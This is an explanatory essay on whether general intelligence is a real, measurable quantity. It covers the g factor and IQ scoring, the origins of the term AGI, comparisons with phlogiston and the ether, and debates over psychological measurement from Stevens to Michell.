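# Is general intelligence a measurable quantity, or a discarded idea like phlogiston?

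## What people mean by "general intelligence"

General intelligence is a supposed single capacity, or overall level of ability, that shows across many kinds of mental task. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they aim to build it into machines. Researchers disagree about whether it exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called it "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

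"General intelligence" has at least three meanings, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. In everyday talk it means being clever overall. In psychology it usually means the g factor, or g, a statistical result about how people differ from one another on mental tests. In AI research it mostly means the capacity to learn and do many kinds of task, which a single mind could have even if there were no others to compare it with.

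### Being clever overall

People called each other clever long before anyone had a test for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares this everyday notion with physical fitness. Fitness is an informal but useful idea, and nobody can reduce it to one factor such as age or muscle mass. We can say that a rower is fitter than most office workers without believing that the body has an organ of fitness. Whether a sprinter is fitter than a long-distance swimmer, though, depends on what they need to be fit for.

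*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates. To call someone intelligent is to say that they can do something and that it is worth doing, and judgments of what is worth doing change. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He thinks the children need not be any more intelligent than those people were, because humanity has accumulated knowledge and moved its effort away from work such as growing food.

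The everyday notion of intelligence has meaning even though its standard shifts. "Healthy" also mixes description with evaluation, and doctors still use it. But someone has to choose a list of tasks before the question of who is "cleverer overall" can have a definite answer, and psychologists chose one by writing tests.

### The g factor

A mental test is a set of problems that everyone takes under the same conditions and that a marker can score. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first standardised one in 1905, according to *High-performing teams*, a paper on collective intelligence. The problems can be simple. In one task that Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) used, people hold four digits in mind while additions and subtractions change them one at a time. In another, they decide as fast as they can whether two strings of five digits match.

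Around the same time as Binet and Simon, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject generally did well in the others. The usual way to express how closely two sets of scores go together is the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose that five people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic |
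|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 |
| Eva | 10 | 9 |

The averages are 6 and 5. For each person, we multiply the distances from the two averages. Ana is 4 below average in vocabulary and 2 below in arithmetic, so she contributes (−4) × (−2) = 8. The five products add up to 30. We then divide by a measure of how widely the scores spread. To calculate it, we square the distances, add them up for each test (40 and 30), multiply the two sums and take the square root, which gives about 34.6. The coefficient is 30 / 34.6, or about 0.87. A value of 1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between the two scores, and below 0 people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

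When psychologists give a large and varied group of people a battery of mental tests, the correlations between the tests are typically all positive. This finding is called the positive manifold. Researchers use factor analysis to extract the factor that summarises it, which they call g.

An IQ score starts as a rank. The test's publisher tests a large sample of people, usually grouped by age, and works out what share of them falls below each raw score. The publisher then converts that share into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. About two-thirds of people on a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 85 and 115. Someone who does better than half the sample gets 100, someone who does better than 84 percent gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 percent gets 130. The bell shape comes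 from this conversion, so it isn't a discovery about minds. If everybody answered twice as many items correctly next year and the publisher recalculated the scores from a new sample, the average IQ would still be 100. Because an IQ test mixes several kinds of problem, a person's IQ also serves as a rough estimate of their standing on g.

### The capacity of one mind

Now suppose all five people in the table had scored 6 in vocabulary and 5 in arithmetic. Every distance from the average would be zero, so the coefficient would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. (If luck changed the scores slightly, the coefficient would have a value, but in a large group it would be close to zero.) Likewise, if all people were equally able on every test, nobody could find a g factor. Yet each person would still have the full capacity to learn to read, keep accounts, cook and argue about politics.

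The reverse can also happen. If a hundred pocket calculators differed only in the speed of their chips, and we timed them at adding, dividing and taking square roots, the fastest ones would finish first on every task. The correlations between tasks would be close to 1, and factor analysis would give a strong general factor, even though none of the calculators can learn anything.

Specialists have confused these two senses. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that g is an evolved mechanism for coping with new problems, such as a flash flood that cuts a person off from the rest of the band. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, replied that this mistakes a variable for a mechanism. Every normal human being has a heart, and we could know this even if all hearts worked equally well, whereas the only evidence for g is the differences between people. g is a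 scale on which each person has a position, like birth weight. Differences in birth weight may lead to differences in health and athletic ability, but the body has no birth-weight module. Borsboom and Dolan also cite Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, who held that a psychology of intelligence could in principle rest on the study of one person, but that g could never have been discovered that way.

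Schmiedek and colleagues tested a related point by having 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine tasks on about 100 separate days, then checking whether a person's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The pattern varied from person to person, and the general factor was much less prominent within individuals than between them. So the structure of one person's performance can't be inferred from the differences between people. The result is weaker evidence about whether a shared mechanism exists, because a mechanism that worked equally well every day would not cause daily ups and downs. Practice also changed some of what the tasks measured. The correlation between their speed tasks and the speed factor of an established test battery fell from 0.58 before the study to 0.28 after it.

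Although the two senses differ in meaning, g might still be evidence for the capacity. *General intelligence*, an essay on the GreaterWrong site, argues that it is at least weak evidence, because without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either. Borsboom and Dolan leave room for a similar view. Differences in how well some mechanism works could produce differences in g without g being that mechanism, just as differences between eyes produce differences in sharpness of sight. But the inference needs other evidence to support it, because a general factor can come from something as simple as chip speed, as the calculators show.

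Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people conflate two ideas of human generality. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can already do a wide range of things, from planning a journey to judging distances. The second is that a human can specialise in any given task, such as medicine or plumbing. They think neither makes humans truly general. The distinction is useful whether or not they are right, because a machine could do a thousand things on release and still be very bad at learning another.

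### Machines and the term AGI

The machines at the centre of the current debate are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few thousand exam questions or programming problems. A model's score is often the percentage it gets right.

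Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, able to work with general knowledge and to take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone picked it up. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. The book came out in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later, by the account in Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*

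The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the name suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, found it insulting because it implied that everyone else's research was frivolous.

Goertzel counts the echo of the g factor among the strengths of the name "artificial general intelligence", but this strength is doubtful. Gubrud's definition concerns what one system can do, and would make sense if only one such system existed, whereas g can only be defined across a population. The essay *General intelligence* argues that someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and has little use for a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons turn more tightly than others. Likewise, it argues, AI researchers are looking for whatever separates humans from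 chimpanzees. Goertzel also concedes that "general" is an awkward word, because no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. Some are based on economically valuable work, others on matching an educated adult or on how efficiently a system learns, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found no agreed definition. The choice has financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under terms Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any OpenAI announcement that it has reached AGI.

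### Four questions

"Is general intelligence real?" bundles together several questions, and a person can consistently say yes to one and no to the next.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor says that the term "general intelligence" does not refer to anything, and likens it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off, in a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) instead treat humans as the paradigm case of general intelligence, which a pocket calculator lacks however well it calculates. According to a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they grant that one can coherently deny that general intelligence exists, but they set that view aside. They therefore assume that it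 exists rather than argue for it. The assumption is fair if the term means the capacity to learn many tasks, which people plainly have to some degree, but it leaves open what that capacity consists of.

A separate question is whether general intelligence is one thing or many. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and these can pull against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Strictly, these are reasons to think that general intelligence is many things, not that it doesn't exist. Someone can also accept g and still think intelligence is many things. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a person with a high g who also has an especially well-developed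 musical sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* still applies the term to machines, but denies that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, reveals broad capacities beyond it.

Even if general intelligence is a single real property, it need not come in measurable amounts. Numbering people from shortest to tallest gives their order, but finding their heights in centimetres takes a tape measure. An IQ is also a rank, converted to a score on a bell curve, so an IQ of 130 does not mean 30 percent more of anything than an IQ of 100. Intelligence also cannot be measured directly. Gignac's *Defining Intelligence* describes it as a psychological construct, an unobservable entity that researchers infer from behaviour. Separate evidence is needed to show that the scores reflect more than an order.

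The remaining question is whether a measure made for people carries over to machines. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety took ten cognitive domains from a leading model of human abilities and scored AI models on them, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested in 2025, scored 57 percent, Fortune (2026) reported. Mitchell's worry in Scientific American about giving machines human exams applies here too. A machine may be unable to do other things that a person with the same score could do. We can infer those other abilities from a person's score because the abilities are correlated among people. Researchers have to test language models to find out whether the same abilities are correlated in them.

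## How phlogiston and the ether were given up, and the case for giving up general intelligence

Critics compare general intelligence with phlogiston and the ether, the medium that physicists once thought light travelled through. Scientists gave up these two ideas for different reasons, so the strength of the comparison depends on which reasons apply to general intelligence.

### Phlogiston

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German chemist and physician, developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century. He held that anything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air. According to the theory, charcoal leaves hardly any ash because it is nearly all phlogiston, and a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

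The theory worked best for metals. Many metals turn into a dull powder in a hot enough fire. Chemists called this powder a calx, and we now call it an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into shiny metal, which is roughly what happens in a smelting furnace. Stahl thought the metal lost its phlogiston in the fire and got it back from the charcoal. So one idea explained burning, rusting and smelting, which don't look much alike. It also explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals would contain phlogiston.

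The difficulty was weight. A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is odd if the metal has lost something. The French physician Jean Rey wrote about this as early as 1630, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau published weighings of one metal after another that showed the same gain. That year Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight too when they burn. (Wood seems to lose weight only because most of what it turns into drifts away as gas.)

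Lavoisier concluded that a burning substance takes something from the air. In the best-known demonstration, described in his textbook of 1789, he kept four ounces of mercury near boiling point for twelve days, in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Red specks of calx formed on the mercury, and the air shrank to 42 or 43 cubic inches. A candle went out at once in what remained. He then gathered the calx, which weighed 45 grains, and heated it more strongly. It yielded 41½ grains of mercury and 7 to 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned dazzlingly. The volume of this gas was about what the air had lost, and its weight accounted for the missing 3½ grains. Lavoisier named the gas oxygen. Joseph Priestley, who had made it in 1774, called it dephlogisticated air, reasoning that air in which candles burn so well must be able to absorb a lot of phlogiston.

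Phlogiston chemists had competing answers to the weight problem. Some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, so that a metal became heavier by losing it. Richard Kirwan held that a metal takes up a gas as its phlogiston leaves. In 1785 Lavoisier called phlogiston a "veritable Proteus", after the Greek god who changed shape, because chemists said it had weight or had none depending on what they needed to explain. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791, but Priestley was still defending it in 1800.

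The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon. Lavoisier's system had large errors of its own. It included caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, and it put oxygen in every acid, although hydrochloric acid contains none. It also had no good explanation of why metals are alike. The modern explanation is that metals share loosely held electrons, and a metal loses electrons when it oxidises, much as Stahl thought it lost phlogiston. Chang does not think that phlogiston exists as Stahl described it, but he argues that chemistry would have done better to keep both systems for a while, and might have reached some later ideas sooner. This cannot be tested, and it is easier to see now than it was in 1790 which part of the phlogiston theory deserved to survive. But Chang is persuasive that the theory had explanatory value,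 and that chemists lost some of it for a time.

### The ether

Sound travels through air and sea waves through water. Light also behaves like a wave, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that it must travel through something, which they called the ether. Since starlight reaches us, the ether had to fill space. The Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so it ought to be moving through the ether at around that speed.

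Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the motion in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves out at right angles, reflected them back and looked at the pattern of bright and dark fringes where they met. The idea is the same as with two swimmers in a river. One swims across and back, the other swims the same distance upstream and back, and the second takes longer. If *L* is the length of each arm, *c* the speed of light and *v* the speed of the Earth through the ether, the two journeys take

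- along the motion: (2*L*/*c*) × 1/(1 − *v*²/*c*²)
- across the motion: (2*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second, so *v*/*c* is one ten-thousandth and *v*²/*c*² is one hundred-millionth. One half of the beam falls behind the other by about *L* × *v*²/*c*². Michelson and Morley used mirrors to fold a path *L* of about 11 metres into each arm, which gives a lag of 0.00000011 metres, or a fifth of a wavelength of light. Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, so the fringes should have moved by twice that, about 0.4 of a fringe. They moved by less than a twentieth of the expected amount.

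This result did not end belief in the ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in their direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect, and by 1904 Lorentz had worked this into a detailed theory. In 1905 Albert Einstein started from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity, and light in empty space has the same speed whatever its source is doing. Lorentz's formulas followed from these, and Einstein remarked that the ether would prove "superfluous". He had not shown that there is no ether, because adding an undetectable one to the theory changes none of its predictions. In a 1920 lecture he even suggested that physicists could use the word "ether" for space as general relativity describes it, as long as they did not imagine that it had parts that move.

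### Different ways for a concept to fail

Sometimes a term refers to nothing. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain a small drift in Mercury's path. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Physicists gave up the ether mainly because they could make the same predictions without it. Better concepts replaced phlogiston. Oxygen explained most of what phlogiston had been used to explain at once, and electrons and chemical energy explained some of the rest much later.

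A concept can fail in one of these ways and survive in another. Chemists have known since 1863 that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and they can explain anything about a piece of jade better by saying which mineral it is. But jade still exists, and jewellers still sell it. So when scientists replace an old term with better ones, that doesn't show that the old term referred to nothing.

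### Vallor's argument

Vallor, who works at the University of Edinburgh, made the comparison on 2 October 2025 at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence, and repeated it the same day in the post that 4gravitons quotes. Vallor took it further in 2026 in a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Put together, the argument runs:

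1. "General intelligence" does not refer to anything real.
2. A richer scientific frame can better explain whatever the concept used to explain.
3. So researchers and policymakers should stop using it.

The claim about reference seems to rest on the structure of the mind. *Why are we looking forward to AGI, when we've already had it*, a Substack essay whose author missed the meeting, reports that one speaker compared pursuing AGI to trying to make artificial phlogiston. The speaker's reported reasons were that the mind consists of specialised modules that together create an illusion of unity, and that nobody who studies how minds work believes in general intelligence. The speaker was presumably Vallor. The summary is second-hand and may be cruder than the talk.

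This reason is not enough as it stands. A car also consists of specialised parts, and it still has a top speed. If the mind consists of modules, it has no single all-purpose mechanism, but it could still have an overall level of ability, or its modules could together produce a capacity to learn many kinds of task. Many of the psychologists who study g think it reflects something real, so it is also untrue that nobody in the field believes in general intelligence, unless the phrase means only an all-purpose mechanism.

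Chen and colleagues, who think that some current AI systems already have general intelligence, compare the evidence for it in machines with the evidence we use for people. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they say that no single test is decisive but that successes add up. This is a sensible way to decide whether somebody has a property that we already have reason to believe in. It is a weaker answer to Vallor, because evidence for phlogiston also seemed to add up for most of a century, as each new metal recovered from its calx looked like another success.

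The abstracts of CFUL's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026* (2026), given at the University of Lisbon's centre for philosophy, offer a different route to Vallor's first premise. They propose that we use the word "intelligence" mainly to evaluate how well someone has exercised capacities such as planning or remembering, and that it doesn't pick out a cognitive capacity at all. This is close to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' view that the word both describes and evaluates. If the proposal is right, AI researchers can still call a machine's performance intelligent, but it makes no sense for them to investigate the nature of intelligence. The lecturer notes that Turing largely managed without the word. Despite its title, his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* uses "intelligence" only twice, and is about whether machines can think and how we could tell.

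However, this view would also undermine the comparison with phlogiston. Stahl meant phlogiston to be an ingredient of things, and he was wrong about what they contain. Someone who calls a dancer graceful isn't claiming that the dancer contains a particular ingredient. If "intelligent" works like "graceful", it doesn't name an ingredient either, so it has not failed as phlogiston did. The mistake would lie with people who turned the adjective into a noun and looked for a substance that it named.

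4gravitons gives a version of the richer frame for computers. Two machines can differ in memory, processing speed, input and output speed, how well their algorithms scale to larger problems, and how good their data are. Once you know all this about a machine, it is hard to see what calling it fairly intelligent would add. The list would be longer for minds. *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (Santa Fe Institute, 2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell, who hosted Vallor's seminar, as saying that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as much more than solving tasks. People also learn quickly from one another and work out how tasks fit together.

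To replace general intelligence as oxygen replaced phlogiston, though, the richer frame also has to explain why abilities are correlated. A list of separate capabilities does not explain why people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes. Someone may be able to explain this without a general capacity. Until someone does, the second premise is plausible as a way to describe a particular mind or machine, but unproven as an explanation of the pattern across people.

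A richer account of intelligence may also keep the term "general intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that we can rank all intelligences along one line. It points out that much depends on such a ranking, including any graph of intelligence growing exponentially, which needs one for its vertical axis. But the paper still uses the term "general intelligence".

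Vallor argues for dropping the term from policy partly because of its effects. The seminar abstract calls "When will AGI arrive?" a bad scientific question and a harmful one for policy. Vallor would rather ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" people and the planet need and don't yet have. This wording keeps the adjective "intelligent", as do the Lisbon lectures. At the Royal Society, according to *75 Years of the Turing Test*, Vallor complained that AGI always lies in the future, which lets people ignore the harm it does now, and suggested asking what exactly a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent. In an earlier essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor also objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for solving problems faster when it has no empathy or capacity for conscious self-reflection.

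These are reasons to be careful with our language even if general intelligence turns out to be real. But a policy term can be useful even if it names nothing a scientist would recognise. Botanists have no category of weeds, since a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want, but governments have weed laws and farmers know how to follow them. "AGI" could similarly be a useful name for a kind of product. So the third step needs a separate argument about whether the term does more harm than good in policy, which the comparison with phlogiston doesn't provide.

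### Jensen drops the word and keeps the factor

Jensen, a defender of g, made an earlier version of Vallor's comparison. In a 1994 book chapter, *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, he called "intelligence" a "phlogistonlike term" and wanted psychologists to drop it immediately. Jensen is also known for heavily contested claims about race and genetic differences in test scores.

Jensen complained that psychologists had failed for nearly a century to agree on what intelligence is. He thought that defining it as whatever intelligence tests measure was empty, and that speaking of several "intelligences", or of practical or social intelligence, only added to the confusion. He also compared the idea of intelligence to animal magnetism, the force that Anton Mesmer believed passed from a hypnotist to a subject. Investigators found no trace of this force apart from the hypnosis it was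 supposed to explain, and "animal magnetism" eventually became just another name for hypnosis.

Jensen replaced intelligence with abilities, by which he meant anything that a person can do deliberately and with some consistency, and that observers can score by an objective standard. One of the examples is jumping hurdles. If we test adults on hurdles of different heights, people who clear one will tend to clear others. From these results we can work out a general hurdle-jumping ability without any theory of what jumping ability is. This general ability is an abstraction, one step away from the jumps. Jensen derived g in the same way, but from mental tests and through many more steps.

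The comparison with phlogiston can therefore be fair for the word "intelligence" but not for g. People who score well on vocabulary tests also tend to score well on puzzles, and this would still be true if everyone stopped using the word "intelligence", just as wood still burned after chemists gave up phlogiston. Jensen also made this point about combustion.

But Jensen did not always treat g as only a fact about scores. In one passage of the chapter he warns that factors have no direct implications for how the brain works, but a few pages later he describes g as "whatever causes" very different tests to correlate. We can observe a correlation, but "whatever causes it" is a placeholder for an explanation. Phlogiston also began as a placeholder, for whatever burning things lose, so the comparison applies to g after all if g means the cause.

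Jensen proposed that g depends on how fast nerves conduct signals, how quickly groups of neurons oscillate and how slowly the traces of recent information fade. In a study of 147 male students, Edward Reed and Jensen estimated the speed of signals from the eye to the visual cortex and compared it with scores on a reasoning test. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.26, depending on which brain signal they timed. Jensen argued that correcting for the narrow range of ability among students would raise the correlations, but he also said that the finding needed ample replication. Unlike the placeholder "whatever causes it", this proposal could turn out to be false. If it is right, g would summarize the joint effect of these brain properties rather than being a separate property.

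Jensen's history is less careful. The chapter presents phlogiston as a substance with negative weight that chemists had no practical way of studying. Negative weight was only one of several answers to the weight problem, as the historians J. R. Partington and Douglas McKie showed in a series of papers that began in 1937. Phlogiston chemists also ran experiments. In the early 1780s Priestley heated a calx of lead in what we now call hydrogen, and saw the gas disappear as metallic lead formed. He wrongly took this as a sign that the gas was phlogiston, but others could check his result. Phlogiston was a testable and productive theory that lost to a better one. If Jensen was right that a century of work on "intelligence" had produced only quarrels over definitions, then the word was in a worse position than phlogiston ever was.

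### Mental energy

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman tried to explain g by suggesting that each person has a general supply of mental energy, which drives specialised "engines" in the brain. One engine might serve for music and another for arithmetic, but all would draw on the same supply. He kept this hypothesis separate from the statistical definition of g, which does not depend on it.

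Spearman's idea of mental energy has little support if taken literally. Physical energy has a unit, the joule, and we can follow it from a power station to a kettle. Nobody has found a way to measure or trace mental energy like this. The brain does use ordinary energy, but people who have more mental energy by Spearman's account don't seem to use more of it. Jensen cites brain scans in which people with higher scores on a reasoning test used less glucose in some regions.

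The image has outlasted the hypothesis as a dead metaphor, so we talk about brainpower and mental horsepower without thinking of engines. But these phrases still suggest that the head holds a stock of something, that some people have more of it, and that it will drive any task we apply it to. These claims about minds need evidence like any others. Treating an abstraction this way, as a thing that causes other things, is called reification.

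The ether shows how a comparison can introduce an unsupported assumption. Physicists had excellent evidence that light behaves like a wave, but they assumed it needed a medium because water waves and sound do. It took them most of a century to see that they could do without one. Still, a term can be sound even if it began as a doubtful metaphor. Electric "current" comes from the idea of electricity as a fluid. Physicists kept the word and learned to measure current in amperes, and an ammeter gives the same reading however its user pictures electricity.

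### Does "intelligent" explain anything?

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor called XiXiDu makes a broader attack on the habit of offering intelligence as an explanation. The post proposes two tests. The first is to delete the word and see whether the claim predicts any less. For example, the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world makes the same predictions without the words "use its superhuman intelligence to". The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and see whether we know any less. In effect, XiXiDu argues that intelligence is a superfluous concept, as the ether was.

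A commenter replied that saying a cheetah won a race because it is fast does explain something, because it might have won through a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger armies, better weapons and luck as the explanation. We could explain further by studying the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain, but we don't always need to, just as we can explain the First World War without starting with electrons.

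This reply answers the charge that the word explains nothing, but only if we can judge the general's intelligence without counting his victories, just as we can time a cheetah outside a race. If our only evidence that Lee was intelligent is that he won, then "he won because he was intelligent" is circular, and "intelligence" has become another name for winning, as "animal magnetism" became another name for hypnosis.

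Commenters on the post discussed this problem. Suppose a general wins four battles in a row, each of which could have gone either way. One general in sixteen would win all four by luck alone. If half of all generals are skilled, and skilled ones always win, the chance that this one is skilled is 1 / (1 + 1/16), or about 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred is skilled, the chance is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/16), or about 14 percent. So four victories may show very little, and one commenter suggested looking at other evidence, such as how well the general plays chess or his grades at the military academy.

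That kind of evidence would break the circle, but using it assumes that ability in one field is evidence of ability in another. A second commenter doubted this because war and chess require largely different knowledge. The first answered that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player and chef, and that humans can hardly have evolved a separate module for submarine tactics. The dog comparison is a good reason to think that humans have some broad advantage over dogs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one human general has more of that advantage than another. To judge that, we need to know how strongly people's abilities correlate.

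"Fast" has another advantage over "intelligent", because we can measure speed in metres per second and work out how many times faster a cheetah is than a horse. Nobody can yet work out how many times more intelligent one general is than another.

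## What makes a property a quantity

A speed of 30 metres per second and an IQ of 130 are both expressed as numbers, but we can do more arithmetic with the speed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information.

### Kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond) according to which scratches which. The step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 2 to 3, and any other rising series of numbers would record the same order. Comparisons of averages can therefore change with the numbers chosen. Suppose one box holds two minerals, of hardness 1 and 10, and a second box holds two of hardness 6. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so the second box seems harder. If we square every number, the minerals stay in the same order, but the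 averages become 50.5 and 36, and the first box seems harder.

An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 30 to 40. But zero is only the freezing point of water, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, something at 60 degrees isn't twice as hot as something at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 isn't twice 86.

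A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Two metres is twice one metre, and it is still twice as long in inches.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, and said they were meant to approximate interval scales. Strictly, means and standard deviations shouldn't be used with ordinal scales, but Stevens tolerated them because they often lead to useful results.

Numbers can stand for amounts of a property only if the property has the right structure. Its levels must be ordered, which means that one of any two different levels is greater, and that if *a* is greater than *b* and *b* is greater than *c*, then *a* is greater than *c*. The levels must also add up as numbers do, so that we can compare one difference with another. With length, we can see this by laying rods end to end. But levels can add up even when combining objects doesn't add their levels together. A temperature rise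 of ten degrees consists of ten rises of one degree, although combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't make water at 80. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi argues in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that critics of psychological measurement have often confused adding levels of a property with combining objects that have it.

### Michell's objection

Joel Michell's *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) separates the task of showing that a property is a quantity from the task of building instruments to estimate its amounts. Michell thinks psychologists skipped the first task. Stevens made it easier to skip by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, a definition that includes even putting numbers on football shirts.

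Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, is harsher. Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, rests on the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities. Michell knows of no evidence for this hypothesis and no research programme that tests it, and complains that the textbooks hardly mention it. No psychological theory explains what would make one test question require exactly twice as much ability as another.

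Michell shows why a property can come in degrees without being a quantity. Suppose rod A is longer than rod C, and we want to know whether the ratio of A to B is larger than the ratio of C to D. If B is shorter than D, the answer is yes, and we need only the order of the rods to know it. If B is longer than D, we also need their lengths. Michell concludes that "order is half of quantity" because, by his calculation, the two cases are equally numerous.

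A test for the other half has existed since 1964, when Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement. It applies when two properties jointly produce a result, as the temperature and pressure of a gas together fix its volume. Researchers look only at which results are larger than which, so they don't need a way to add the properties up directly. In a mental test, the two properties are a person's ability and a question's difficulty, and the result is the chance of a right answer. Here is an invented example:

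| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Gus | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| Hana | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Hana does better than Gus on every question, Gus does better than Fay, and all three find the same questions harder, so both the people and the questions have a consistent order. Suppose that ability and difficulty are quantities, and that the chance of success depends only on how far ability exceeds difficulty. Gus does better on the hard question than Fay does on the medium one, so Gus's lead over Fay must be bigger than the step from medium to hard. Hana does better on the medium question than Gus does on the easy one, so Hana's lead over Gus must be bigger than the step from easy to medium. Together, these mean that Hana's lead over Fay must be bigger than the whole step from easy to hard, so Hana should do better on the hard question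 than Fay does on the easy one. But Hana's chance is 50 percent and Fay's is 60, so no amounts of ability and difficulty could produce this table.

The condition that the table breaks is called double cancellation. Larger tables have to meet further conditions of the same kind, so meeting this one proves little. Failing it is also inconclusive, because Fay might simply have practised the easy question at school. Still, double cancellation is a real test, and it is relevant to g. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a book by Michell, quotes the book's point that conjoint measurement applies directly to Spearman's theory. That theory treats a score as the sum of a general ability and a specific one, which makes sense only if both are quantities.

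In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that Michell's arguments apply to older test theory but are largely irrelevant to modern statistical models of test answers. The simplest of these is the Rasch model, in which the odds of a right answer equal the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty. Someone with an ability of 2 has odds of 2 to 1, or a two-thirds chance, of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. Researchers check whether such a model fits the data, which Borsboom and Mellenbergh think also tests whether ability is a quantity.

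Michell answers that a good fit is weak evidence, because test makers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. He also sees a paradox. If we removed all luck and distraction from a test, people would pass every question up to their level and fail every harder one. The results would then show only the order of people's abilities, so the apparent amounts of ability come from the errors.

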